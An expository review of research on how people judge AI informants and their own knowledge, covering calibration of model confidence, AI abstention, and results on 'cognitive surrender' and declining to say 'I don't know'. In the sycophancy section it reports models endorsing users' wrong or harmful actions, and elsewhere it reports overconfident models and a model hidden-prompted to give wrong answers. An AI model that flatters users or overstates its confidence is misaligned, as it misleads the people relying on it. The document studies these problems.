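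The researchers also didn't measure metacognition directly. They inferred doubt from pauses and from what people wrote after each task, and didn't ask for confidence ratings because they worried that doing so would change how people behaved. A long pause might mean doubt, but it might also mean that someone was reading or had stepped away. Nine people are also too few to show that follow-up questions generally go with overreliance. In Riedl and Weidmann's data, challenging the AI counted towards a score that predicted success. The two results are compatible if a challenge helps when the AI's response depends on whether its original answer was right, and misleads when the AI defends its answer either way.

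## Whether findings about human informants carry over to conversational AI

People mostly learn how to question an informant, and how to interpret the answer, by dealing with other people. Research on how people judge informants also relies mostly on human informants, or on invented advisers who stand in for them. Applying it to a chatbot requires several assumptions:

- People apply the same cues to an AI as to a person.
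- An AI's answers contain those cues.
- The cues track the AI's accuracy.
- Success on one question predicts success on similar questions.
- The AI's answer doesn't depend on what the user seems to believe.

If people look for familiar cues and an AI's answers contain them, people will respond to those cues as they do with human informants. For example, users would trust a confident chatbot more than a hesitant one. But their skill at judging informants carries over only if the cues mean roughly the same thing when they come from an AI. Someone who can hear when a pharmacist is guessing has no advantage with a chatbot whose tone is unrelated to its accuracy, and may do worse by relying on tone.

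### Whether people judge an AI as they would a person

Researchers can test whether people treat AI and human informants alike by giving them the same text and changing only its supposed author. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind with 801 people. Participants imagined being in a personal dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. An AI had written all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written theirs and told others that an AI had.

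Participants trusted the supposed AI less than the supposed person, rating its competence about half a point lower on a seven-point scale and its integrity about a full point lower. But the label had no detectable effect on how much the reply changed their view of who was in the right. Being told that advice comes from an AI may therefore lower people's trust in the source without making the advice less influential.

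People also seem to predict what an AI will do from what they and others would do. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants' predictions of an AI's choices leaned towards what they would choose themselves and, separately, towards what they expected other people to choose. Participants predicted the AI's preferences rather than its knowledge, but the results suggest that people simulate an AI much as they might simulate a friend.

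Both results concern the cues, and there is much less evidence about the skill. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (2026) gave one group guidance from humans and another guidance from AI, then measured how well participants' confidence separated their right judgments from their wrong ones. This measure, meta-d′, was 0.09 with human guidance and 0.13 with AI guidance. The groups scored similarly, but mainly because neither had much insight into its own judgments. A proper test would check whether the people who are best at judging human informants are also best at judging AI informants, but none of these studies did that.

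### What people can tell from an AI's answer

A pharmacist who is unsure may pause, frown or speak more slowly. A chatbot's written answer has none of these signs, so users have to rely mostly on its wording.

The wording of a model's answer can leave out a lot of useful information about the model's confidence. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of text, and the probability of its chosen answer can serve as a measure of its confidence. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared this measure with users' impressions. In their first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, which are all old models now.

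The models' hidden confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an area under the curve of 0.75 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. Participants' estimates scored only 0.59 to 0.60, a difference Steyvers and colleagues call the discrimination gap. They also found a calibration gap, meaning that participants' estimates matched the models' actual accuracy less well than the hidden confidence did. On multiple-choice questions, participants mostly overestimated the models' accuracy.

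The choice of questions may have exaggerated this overestimation. The researchers picked questions to cover the range of model confidence fairly evenly, so they included more low-confidence answers than the models usually give. The models got only 50% to 55% of the multiple-choice questions right. Participants who expected an ordinary mix of questions would have had good reason to expect higher accuracy.

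In a second experiment with 179 people, the explanations began with wording such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Participants were more confident when the wording was more confident, much as one would expect with a human adviser. But they were also more confident when the explanation was longer. The median length was 115 words for GPT-3.5's long explanations, 34 for its short ones and about nine for answers that gave no reasons. Participants were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they read long explanations (an average area of 0.54) than when they read only the answer and how sure the model was (0.57).

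Length may be a reasonable cue with people, since someone who knows little about drug interactions will often run out of things to say. But a language model can write a long explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. People seem to rely on length with AI too, but it doesn't seem to help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

To test whether more informative wording would help, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings from cases where the wording happened to match the model's hidden confidence. Both gaps narrowed in this subset. This was a simulation based on existing ratings, so nobody had used an AI that consistently matched its wording to its confidence.

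Better judgments of the AI also didn't lead participants to better answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants agreed with the AI 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions. Most participants had little specialist knowledge, so even when they recognised a doubtful answer, they had no better one to give. The woman with high blood pressure is better placed because she can ring the pharmacist.

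### How well current models' stated confidence tracks accuracy

Users can't normally see a model's probabilities, but they can ask it how sure it is. How much they learn from asking varies a lot between models.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked models for their confidence on multiple-choice questions and calculated Brier scores, for which lower is better. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.103 and was consistently underconfident. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Someone who said 50% every time would score 0.25, so users would have done better to ignore Flash-Lite's percentages. Two models beat the human tester, although one tester is a weak baseline. Brier scores also reward accuracy, so some of the difference between models may not reflect metacognition.

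Larger models and those that reasoned for longer generally did better, but newer models weren't always better calibrated. This makes it harder for users to learn from experience how much to trust a chatbot's stated confidence than a pharmacist's, because a company can replace the model behind the chatbot with one whose "90% sure" means something different.

Overconfidence is still common among AI models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reported about 98% confidence on average but was right about 82% of the time. Nearly all of its ratings were between 90% and 100%, so users who learned to subtract 16 points still wouldn't know which answers to doubt. Anthropic's Fable 5 spread its ratings more widely and was close to calibrated under normal conditions, but it was mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried.

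A model's stated confidence can be much less accurate at the limits of its ability. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it settled only about 10%. The selection probably widened the gap, because a model that picks the problems it rates most promising will tend to pick ones whose difficulty it has underestimated, as people do when they choose their own projects. Few users ask about open conjectures, but the result is a warning about any question whose answer is hard to check.

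Some studies have models predict whether they will succeed at a task before they try it. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) did this with 1,140 Python programming tasks. Every model was overconfident, but most predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) had models rate the difficulty of tasks from a graduate economics exam without solving them. The models recognised the very hardest tasks, but their ratings of the rest were barely related to how often they succeeded. Models may therefore give useful warnings about extreme cases, but most questions people ask are less extreme.

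### When a less accurate AI is more useful

An AI whose confidence is informative can help people more than one that is right more often. *Beyond Accuracy*, by Li and Steyvers, works out when this happens. The user should follow the AI whenever its confidence implies that it is more likely to be right than they are, and otherwise keep their own answer. This gives a cut-off on the AI's confidence, and the user's final accuracy is:

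final accuracy = a(1 − m) + h[am + (1 − a)c]

Here *a* is the AI's accuracy and *h* is the user's. The user ignores the AI's answers below the cut-off, and so misses a share *m* of its right answers and catches a share *c* of its wrong ones. The formula assumes that the user is equally likely to be right on every question, whether or not the AI is right.

With perfect metacognitive sensitivity, the user misses no right answers and catches every wrong one, so the formula becomes a + (1 − a)h. A person who is right 55% of the time would reach 80% with a perfectly sensitive AI that is also right 55% of the time. An AI that is right 66% of the time but equally confident in every answer would get them only to 66%. In general, a less accurate but perfectly sensitive AI is the better choice if:

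user's accuracy > (higher AI accuracy − lower AI accuracy) / (1 − lower AI accuracy)

If one AI is 66% accurate and another is 55% accurate but flags its doubtful answers, the second is the better choice only for a user who would be right more than 24% of the time on their own. Someone who knows almost nothing should choose the more accurate AI, because a warning that an answer is doubtful helps only if they have a better alternative.

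Real sensitivity is never perfect, so Li and Steyvers assume that the AI's confidence follows one bell curve for right answers and another for wrong ones. By their formula, a person who is right 55% of the time would reach about 71% accuracy with an AI that is 66% accurate and has an area under the curve of 0.76. The same person would reach about 77% with an AI that is only 55% accurate but has an area under the curve of 0.99.

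In the experiment by Li and Steyvers, participants judged which colour of dot was most common. Four of the AIs were 66% accurate. A fifth was right only 55% of the time, about as often as the participants themselves, but its confidence was highly informative, with an area of 0.99. Participants who used it reached 78% accuracy, significantly better than the 67% to 73% reached with three of the 66%-accurate AIs, whose confidence was less informative.

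Participants had a good chance to work out what the confidence ratings meant, because they saw a rating from 0 to 100 and learned the right answer after each of 100 trials. Chatbot users usually get neither ratings nor feedback. The fifth AI's sensitivity was also far higher than anything Steyvers and colleagues found in language models. Li and Steyvers looked at 102 versions of older language models on a reading test and found that accuracy and sensitivity correlated at 0.84. Some models had low accuracy and high sensitivity, but the correlation suggests that people choosing between real models may seldom have to give up much accuracy to get better sensitivity.

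Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognitive sensitivity*, make a parallel argument from research on people who make perceptual judgments together. They note that people often trust a confident AI more even when it is wrong, and argue that information about an AI's metacognitive sensitivity would help people decide when to follow it. They propose future tests but report no new experiment. *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making* supports the idea with image-classification data, in which greater sensitivity in either the human or the AI could improve their joint decisions.

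### Misleading confidence and silence

People may follow an AI's confidence even when that confidence is a nearly useless guide to whether its answers are right. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI that was right half the time. The AI expressed high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one on eight puzzles, did the reverse on seven, and expressed medium confidence on the other five.

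Advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when the label was accurate and by only 2 when it was misleading. Fregosi and colleagues describe this as the effect of calibration, but each person saw both accurate and misleading labels from the same AI. Of the 15 puzzles with a high or low label, the label was accurate on eight, about what would be expected by chance. Participants would have lost little by ignoring the labels, but they seem to have followed them.

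In this study, people more often went wrong by rejecting correct advice from a hesitant AI than by accepting wrong advice from a confident one. The researchers calculated an index of how often people who had answered wrongly rejected correct advice, where 1 means they rejected it as often as they accepted it. The index was 0.53 when the AI was confident and 5.96 when it was hesitant. A similar index for people who gave up a right answer to follow wrong advice was 0.46 when the AI was confident, so even then they usually kept their own answer. An AI can therefore do harm by hedging too much as well as by never hedging.

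An AI can also decline to answer. People might trust an informant more if it stays silent when it can't help, because this suggests that it knows its limits. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested this with 455 people who each made eight personal-finance decisions. For one group, the AI gave advice every time. For the other, it displayed "No advice available" on two decisions. The researchers told this group that the AI gave advice when it judged that its input would be beneficial, but the silences were random.

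On the last two decisions, both groups received advice under the same rules. Among the 115 people who rated their financial expertise most highly, 53% of those who had experienced silences accepted the advice, compared with 38% of those who hadn't. Among everyone else, the figures were 68% and 73%. The difference in how the two expertise groups responded to silences was statistically significant, although the drop among people with lower self-rated expertise was not.

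All the advice was sound and the silences carried no information, so better advice can't explain the result. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that silence spares self-described experts the effort of comparing advice with their own judgment. Experts in the comparison group may also have had reason to become less receptive, because where the other group got silence, they got two recommendations to switch to an alternative, even if their own choice was equally good. And since two options were equally good in every decision, accepting the advice often made the decision no better or worse.

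### Predicting which questions an AI will get right

People expect a pharmacist who can explain a rare drug interaction to know the usual dose of ibuprofen. With people, success on a hard question is good evidence that they can answer easier ones in the same subject. It may not be good evidence with an AI, which might answer a hard question correctly and get an easier one wrong.

An early test used a system that answered questions about photographs. Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues (2017), in *It Takes Two to Tango*, asked people with almost no experience of the system to predict whether it would answer correctly. Their predictions were right about 60% of the time, slightly less than the 62% they would have scored by always predicting success. Participants expected the system to be right on 75% of questions, and were often optimistic about its counting, which such systems did badly.

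In a further test, each person saw a single question, such as "How many people are there?", paired with 100 different photographs. People who were told after each of the first 50 whether the system had been right were about 13 percentage points more accurate on the next 50 than people who received no feedback. For each of seven questions, only two people took each version of the test, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

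Displaying the system's confidence gave no detectable further benefit. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found this surprising, but the display may have given people little useful information. A simple cut-off on the system's confidence in its top answer correctly predicted whether the system would succeed only 60% of the time, barely better than always predicting success.

Chatbot users usually have to generalise from a handful of answers on different subjects, rather than from 50 answers to the same question that they know to be right or wrong. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of people generalising in this way. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw its answer to another question, and could then revise their estimate. The questions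 came from 79 kinds of task, including law, mathematics and literature.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants didn't revise their estimate, and a language-processing program could partly predict which pairs would change their minds. Vafa and colleagues used these patterns to estimate how well people would choose questions for different models. Larger models did better when mistakes mattered little, but when mistakes were serious, the largest models could do worse on the questions people chose for them, because a few good answers made people too confident. The researchers calculated this from their model of how people generalise and didn't observe anyone using an AI for high-stakes decisions.

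They also give an example of how a more capable AI can produce worse results. One AI can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who recognises the first AI's limits asks it only about arithmetic and always gets right answers. The same user sees the second AI solve multivariable problems, assumes it can do all mathematics, and asks it about all three subjects equally often, so a third of its answers are wrong.

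In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux find that people treat an AI's failure on a task that is easy for humans, or its success on one that is hard for humans, as strong evidence about its overall ability. If the woman's chatbot miscounts the tablets in a packet, she may stop trusting it about drug interactions, and if it explains kidney function well, she may trust it to add up her doses. Both conclusions would be fairly sensible about a pharmacist. Dreyfuss and Raux's laboratory experiments show that this habit distorts people's beliefs about AI and can lead to poor decisions about when to use it. They also found signs of it in a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice.

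*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) cites a finding by Carlini that people were only marginally better than chance at predicting GPT-4's performance, and another study in which people's predictions became less reliable as AI systems became more capable. This may be because more capable systems make fewer obvious mistakes for people to learn from.

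Human judgments of difficulty can still help predict how well an AI will perform. In *SciPredict* (2026), language models predicted the outcomes of scientific experiments. They did better on questions that human experts rated as easier and more feasible to predict, but the models' own ratings were a poor guide to their accuracy. The experts' ratings may have worked because they were judging one kind of task in fields they knew, whereas the people Dreyfuss and Raux describe were judging an AI's overall ability. A pharmacist might therefore be quite good at predicting which drug questions a chatbot will get wrong, but no better than anyone else at predicting how well it will answer questions about tax.

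### When an AI agrees with its user

When people get no feedback on whether advice was correct, they often judge an adviser by how much it agrees with them. This can work if the adviser answers independently, but conversational AI may adjust its answers to fit what the user seems to think, a tendency known as sycophancy. Users can then mistake its agreement for independent evidence.

Cheng and colleagues measured a social form of sycophancy, in which an AI endorses what users have done or plan to do. They tested 11 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on three sets of prompts. On 3,027 general requests for advice, the models endorsed users' actions 48% more than people did. The second set contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with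 them in 51% of cases. The third set contained 6,560 statements about harmful, dishonest or illegal actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed 47% of them.

Overall, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This seems to mean 49 percentage points rather than a relative increase, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero by design. The Reddit community may be harsher than most people's friends, although the researchers report similar conclusions with other human comparisons.

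In three experiments with 2,405 people, those who received sycophantic replies felt more in the right than those who received critical ones. The difference was about 1.5 to 2 points on a seven-point scale when people imagined being in a dispute, and about 1 point when they talked to an AI about a real conflict of their own. Those who received sycophantic replies were also less willing to apologise or make amends, yet they rated the replies as higher in quality and trusted the AI more. Some described it as "objective" or "fair".

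The experiments had no neutral condition because the researchers found that people tended to take neutral replies as approval. They therefore can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. They also tested only short exchanges. Dana Calacci, who studies the social effects of AI, told Scientific American that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people interact with a model.

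A simple derivation, which is not an experimental finding, shows how sycophancy would weaken agreement as a cue to accuracy. Suppose an AI repeats the user's view with probability *s*, and otherwise answers a yes-or-no question independently with accuracy *a*. If the user is right with probability *q*, then:

P(agree) = s + (1 − s)[qa + (1 − q)(1 − a)]

The part in square brackets is the agreement rate for an independent informant. If two AIs echo the user equally often but have different accuracies, a₁ and a₂, the first *s* cancels when we subtract one agreement rate from the other:

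difference in agreement = (1 − s)(2q − 1)(a₁ − a₂)

Agreement therefore helps less in telling a better AI from a worse one, because the gap between their rates of agreement with the user is multiplied by 1 − s. For a user who is right 80% of the time, independent AIs that are 90% and 60% accurate would agree with the user on 74% and 56% of questions. If both echo the user half the time, the figures rise to 87% and 78%, and the gap falls from 18 percentage points to 9. The user would then need to ask about two and a half times as many questions to tell them apart as reliably.

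The problem is worse if the AIs differ in how often they echo the user. A 60% accurate AI that echoes the user half the time agrees with them on 78% of questions, which is more often than a 90% accurate AI that never echoes. Someone who chose between the two by agreement would pick the less accurate one, however well they knew their own chance of being right.

When an AI sometimes echoes the user's answer, its agreement on a single question also becomes less informative, but its disagreement doesn't. Suppose the user is 70% sure of an answer and the AI is right 80% of the time when it answers independently. If the AI never echoes, its agreement should raise the user's confidence to 90%. If it echoes half the time, its agreement should raise the user's confidence to only 78%. Disagreement should lower the user's confidence to 37% in either case, because an AI that disagrees can't have been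 echoing.

The figures that Cheng and colleagues report don't give *s* directly, because endorsing someone's behaviour is different from repeating their answer to a factual question. On plain facts, *s* may be fairly small. In the test of repeated false statements that Hedrih described, even the least resistant model agreed in only 12.3% of its replies, so it can't have echoed its users more often than that. But those statements were deliberately false, and a model may agree with users more readily when the right answer is less clear.

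An AI also can't echo a user's view if it has no sign of what that view is. "Can I take ibuprofen with ramipril?" reveals much less about what the user thinks than "Ibuprofen is fine with ramipril, isn't it?"

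## How using AI changes people's judgment of their own knowledge

People's judgments of their own knowledge affect how they use an informant, but the informant can also change those judgments. Suppose a chatbot explains to the woman with high blood pressure how ibuprofen affects the kidneys. Afterwards she may overrate what she knows about medicines, and so ask too little next time. Or she may recognize that the knowledge is the chatbot's but be too sure that it is right. She ends up more confident in both cases, so researchers have to ask separately how confident she is in her own knowledge and in the chatbot's answer.

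### Looking things up online

Search engines seem to make people overrate their own knowledge. Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil tested this in nine experiments published in 2015. People who had just looked up explanations online thought they could explain more about unrelated topics than people who hadn't searched. The difference remained when the researchers controlled for time spent and content read. People who had searched also expected more activity in their brains while they answered, so they probably weren't just rating what they could find online.

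In four experiments, Eliseev and Marsh (2023, *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*) replicated the finding that people who search for explanations rate their ability to explain things more highly than people who read the same explanations without searching.

Searching for information on one topic may make people more confident about unrelated topics because they lose track of who knows what. Similarly, both members of a couple may feel they know the way to a restaurant when only one of them has driven there. The search can't have taught people about the unrelated topics, so it gives them no grounds for the extra confidence. But their higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate, because someone who had underrated their knowledge would end up with a more accurate rating. To measure accuracy, researchers would have to score people's explanations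 as well as collect their ratings.

### Law-school problems with and without ChatGPT

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues studied how people judge work they have done with an AI. They posted their paper, *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, in 2024, and *Computers in Human Behavior* published the research in October 2025. In their first study, 246 people in the US answered 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test. GPT-4o was available beside each problem, and participants had to send it at least one message before answering.

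With AI, participants solved 13.0 problems correctly on average but thought they had solved 16.5. In an earlier study by Jansen and colleagues, 3,543 people did the same problems without AI and averaged 9.5. GPT-4o alone averaged 13.65 over 100 attempts, so participants would have done slightly better on average by copying its answers.

The second study had its own comparison group, and its 452 participants could earn a £0.50 bonus for accurately estimating their scores. The 245 people with ChatGPT solved 13.3 problems on average and estimated 17.1. The 207 people without it solved 9.7 and estimated 13.6. Both groups overestimated their scores by almost the same amount, 3.8 problems with AI and 3.9 without.

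People did overestimate their performance when they used AI, but the better-controlled study gives no sign that AI was the cause. That is hard to reconcile with the headline of Aalto University's news release about the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. People were also about equally good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones with AI (area under the curve 0.62) and without it (0.61).

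The two groups may still have been wrong about different things. In the first study, participants also estimated how many of the 20 problems they could solve without AI. Their average estimate was 11.6 both before and after the task, so using AI did not inflate their opinion of their own reasoning. But on average they thought the AI alone would have solved 17.7, about four more than it did. A few impossible answers above 20 may have raised that estimate a little. Their main mistake seems to have been overrating the AI, which is a failure of epistemic monitoring.

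That fits the event-planning experiments, in which AI advice had no detectable effect on people's confidence before an event they planned alone. It fits less well with the internet studies. Asking people how they would do "without AI" may remind them where the answers came from, but people rating their knowledge after a search get no such reminder. In the internet studies, people also rated their knowledge of unrelated topics, while Fernandes and colleagues asked about the same kind of problem.

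Many participants had little basis for judging their answers. When asked how they had used the chatbot, 59% described relying on it heavily, for example by pasting in questions and accepting the replies. Participants sent an average of about 2.4 messages per question, although Aalto University reports that most people rarely sent more than one. Roughly three-quarters of all messages were just copies of the problem.

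People who rated their technical understanding of AI higher tended to overestimate their scores slightly more, with correlations of 0.21 in the first study and 0.20 in the second. These correlations account for about 4% of the variation in overestimation, and people who rate themselves generously on everything would produce the same pattern. Still, the results suggest that knowing how AI works, or thinking that one knows, does not protect against trusting it too much.

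### What happens to the gap between weak and strong performers

Without AI, the worst performers usually overestimate themselves the most, a pattern Kruger and Dunning described. Fernandes and colleagues report that this pattern disappears when people use AI, but in the raw scores it only shrinks. In the first study, the lowest-scoring group got 10.8 right and estimated 15.3, while the highest-scoring group got 16 right and estimated 17.7. In the second, the difference in overestimation between the bottom and top groups was 0.73 standard deviations with AI and 1.42 without.

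The claim that the pattern disappears comes from a statistical model:

actual share right = Φ(skill)

estimated share right = Φ((skill + b) / σ)

Φ uses a bell curve to turn a skill score into a percentage. The bias b raises everyone's estimates. When the noise σ is above 1, it pulls estimates toward the middle, so weak performers overrate themselves and strong performers underrate themselves. In the second study, σ was about 1.5 without AI and 1.1 with it. The value of 1.1 was too close to 1 to distinguish from no noise.

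The model and the raw scores can both be right. Suppose σ is exactly 1 and b is 0.45, as in the first study. Someone who gets 50% right will estimate 67%, and someone who gets 84% right will estimate 93%. The weaker performer overestimates by 17 points and the stronger by 9, only because the stronger performer is closer to 100%.

Fernandes and colleagues partly acknowledge a less flattering explanation for the change. AI made people's scores more alike, reducing the standard deviation from 3.6 problems to 2.4. If most people copy the same chatbot, the difference between a score of 12 and a score of 15 depends less on their reasoning and more on which answers the chatbot happened to give them. Weak performers may have misjudged themselves less because skill affected scores less, rather than because they became more self-aware.

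### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Before people estimate how well they have done, they have to decide whether they know enough to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how AI advice affects that decision in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers picked details that people seldom write about so that the AI, Step 3.5 Flash, would tend to make something up, and it got almost every answer wrong.

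In the first experiment, 36% of responses were "I don't know" or equivalent when people had no AI, and 6% when they could consult it. In the second, which used recorded AI answers to avoid technical failures, the figures were 44% and 3%.

The last three experiments added payments for some participants, who earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. Each pair of figures below gives the result without AI first, then with AI.

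| Experiment | Payment | "I don't know" | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third (812 people) | No | 17%, 1% | 28%, 10% |
| | Yes | 21%, 2% | 33%, 17% |
| Fourth (843 people) | No | 32%, 2% | 28%, 11% |
| | Yes | 41%, 8% | 27%, 16% |
| Fifth (853 people) | No | 35%, 1% | 27%, 7% |
| | Yes | 39%, 7% | 27%, 14% |

Across the unpaid groups in these three experiments, accuracy fell from 27.5% without AI to 9.2% with it. Someone who copied every AI answer would have scored about the same, roughly 6% to 11%, because one of the 18 recorded AI answers was acceptable (a green turtle) and another came close (white uniforms with dark blue trim).

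The scoring somewhat exaggerates the drop in accuracy. Participants could get credit for answering "a car" when asked what vehicle a character drives, so a vague guess could count as right while the AI's "Fiat 500" counted as wrong. This can't explain the whole drop, because the accuracy figures cover all six questions.

Only the third experiment measured confidence. Unpaid participants without AI were 30% confident on average and got 28% right, which is close to perfect calibration. Those with AI were 76% confident and got 10% right.

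These figures suggest that the problem was monitoring rather than control. For a paid participant who is right with probability p, the expected gain from answering is 10p − 10(1 − p) cents, so answering is worthwhile if p is above 50%. Paid participants with AI were 74% confident on average, which justified answering, but their confidence was far too high. In the fourth experiment, they would have lost an average of 36 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for paid participants without AI.

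Payment made people more careful. In the third and fourth experiments, it reduced the number of questions on which they consulted the AI by about 0.5 to 0.75 out of six. In the fifth, the advice appeared automatically, so the gain in accuracy must have come from people rejecting it more often. Payment did not detectably increase "I don't know" responses in the third experiment, but it did among people with AI in the fourth and fifth, where every question came with a reminder of the payments.

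Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that payment would do less to restore "I don't know" answers when AI was available, but they found no sign of this. Payment helped a little with or without AI, and the effect of AI remained very large. The sums were small, though, and people might be more careful if a mistake could lose them their job or harm their health.

The researchers contrast these results with egocentric discounting, but different procedures may explain much of the contrast. In a judge-adviser task, people commit to an answer before they see the advice. Here, participants could see the AI's answer first, and many had no answer of their own to defend.

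### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) define cognitive surrender as adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny and treating it as one's own judgment. They distinguish this from offloading, in which people hand over part of a task but keep thinking about it, as when someone uses a calculator and notices that the total looks too large.

Their experiments used seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Of the 359 participants in the first experiment, 121 worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at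 random.

People who could consult the AI did so on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People who worked alone solved 46% of the puzzles. Those who could consult the AI solved 71% when the AI's answers were correct and 32% when they were wrong.

The 80% figure overstates how often the AI misled people. The AI's wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach unaided, and people working alone got more than half the puzzles wrong. Someone who had already settled on 10 cents and asked the AI to check would count as having surrendered. The 14-point drop in accuracy is a better measure of the harm. If wrong advice affected people only when they opened the chat, it lowered their accuracy on those puzzles by about 27 points, which is a large effect but much smaller than 80%.

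In the second experiment, half of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. These participants consulted the AI slightly less often than the others (50% of puzzles compared with 54%), although Shaw and Nave had expected time pressure to make people depend on it more. The researchers found no clear change in how selectively people followed the AI's advice. Time pressure made people less accurate whether or not they had help.

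Shaw and Nave treat AI as "System 3", a third kind of thinking alongside intuition and deliberation. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), they argue that it influences today's decisions as much as the other two. The experiments show that people often follow an informant that sounds confident, but they don't establish Shaw and Nave's claim. The same could happen with a confident friend, and none of the experiments included a human adviser for comparison.

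### Whether people lose overall

An experimenter can make almost any trusted source look dangerous by studying only the cases where it is wrong. If a pharmacist is right 98% of the time, people who always follow the pharmacist's advice will do well, but a study of the other 2% would find them repeatedly making mistakes. To know whether relying on a source harms people overall, researchers also need to know how often it is right.

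Shaw and Nave's participants gained overall, even though the AI gave wrong answers about half the time. Averaging the two kinds of puzzle gives an accuracy of about 51% with AI, compared with 46% without it. If people behaved the same way whatever the AI's accuracy, and r is the share of puzzles it gets right, they would get this share right:

accuracy = 0.71r + 0.315(1 − r)

This exceeds 46% whenever the AI is right more than about 36% of the time. If the AI were right 90% of the time, people would get 67% of the puzzles right, while someone who copied every answer would get 90% right. People would therefore lose more by consulting the AI on only half the puzzles than by trusting it too much when they did. They would probably consult a better AI more often, so the real figure might be higher than 67%.

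Shaw and Nave say that surrender isn't inherently irrational, and that deferring to a better system may even be the best policy. Marcoccia and colleagues, however, argue that sensible delegation can't explain why people stopped saying "I don't know", because the AI in their study was nearly always wrong.

That argument fails to distinguish how reliable the AI was from how reliable people had reason to think it was. Participants got no feedback and no indication that the researchers had chosen questions to make the AI fail. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one but often answered the others correctly. Someone used to models like these could reasonably expect a good answer about a film, and someone with an answer that is probably right should say "I don't know" less often. Marcoccia and colleagues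 acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right.

Accuracy isn't everything, however, because some mistakes cost far more than admitting ignorance. If a right answer gains G and a wrong one loses L, compared with not answering, then answering is worthwhile only when:

chance of being right > L / (G + L)

If a mistake about ibuprofen would do the woman as much harm as a right answer would do her good, she should be at least 50% sure before acting. If it would do nine times as much harm, she should be at least 90% sure. A chatbot that is right 76% of the time would then be worth consulting, but not worth following without a second source. Her doubt is useful because it leads her to ask the pharmacist, so an AI that removes it could do harm even if it makes her right more often.

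### How well people detect the exceptions

In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people's confidence gave them little help in telling when the AI was wrong. People with AI were 12 points more confident on average than people without it (77% versus 65%), although their accuracy differed by only about five points. People who had received more wrong answers from the AI weren't significantly less confident.

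The third experiment, with 450 people, measured confidence after every puzzle. People were about five points more confident when the AI was available. More confident answers were more likely to be right, but people were no more confident when the AI was right than when it was wrong.

In the first experiment, people detected some mistakes, rejecting 20% of the AI's wrong answers and 7% of its right ones. But people who rejected answers at these rates would be poor at correcting a good AI. If it gave 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, they would reject about 66 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so roughly three in four rejections would be mistakes.

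Participants who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow the AI's wrong advice, while those who trusted AI more were more likely to. Those with a higher need for cognition, meaning they enjoy effortful thinking more, were more accurate when the AI was wrong, but this trait didn't reliably predict whether people followed wrong advice once they had asked the AI. Shaw and Nave didn't measure metacognitive efficiency, so we can't tell from their results whether better self-knowledge helps. Someone who can solve the bat-and-ball puzzle may reject a wrong answer because they know the right one, without being any better at judging what they know.

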